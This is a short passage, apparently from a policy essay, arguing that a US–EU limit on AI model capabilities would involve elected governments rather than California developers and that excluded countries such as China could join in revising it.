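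Those countries have no vote now either. Developers, mostly in California, choose their own limits, and the rest of the world bears the remaining risk. A transatlantic limit would at least involve elected governments and might reduce the danger for people who had no part in setting it. Their exclusion is a reason to let other countries, particularly China, join and help revise the limit. Von der Leyen warned in September that adversaries would soon have models capable of unprecedented hacking, and a US–EU agreement would not bind those adversaries.
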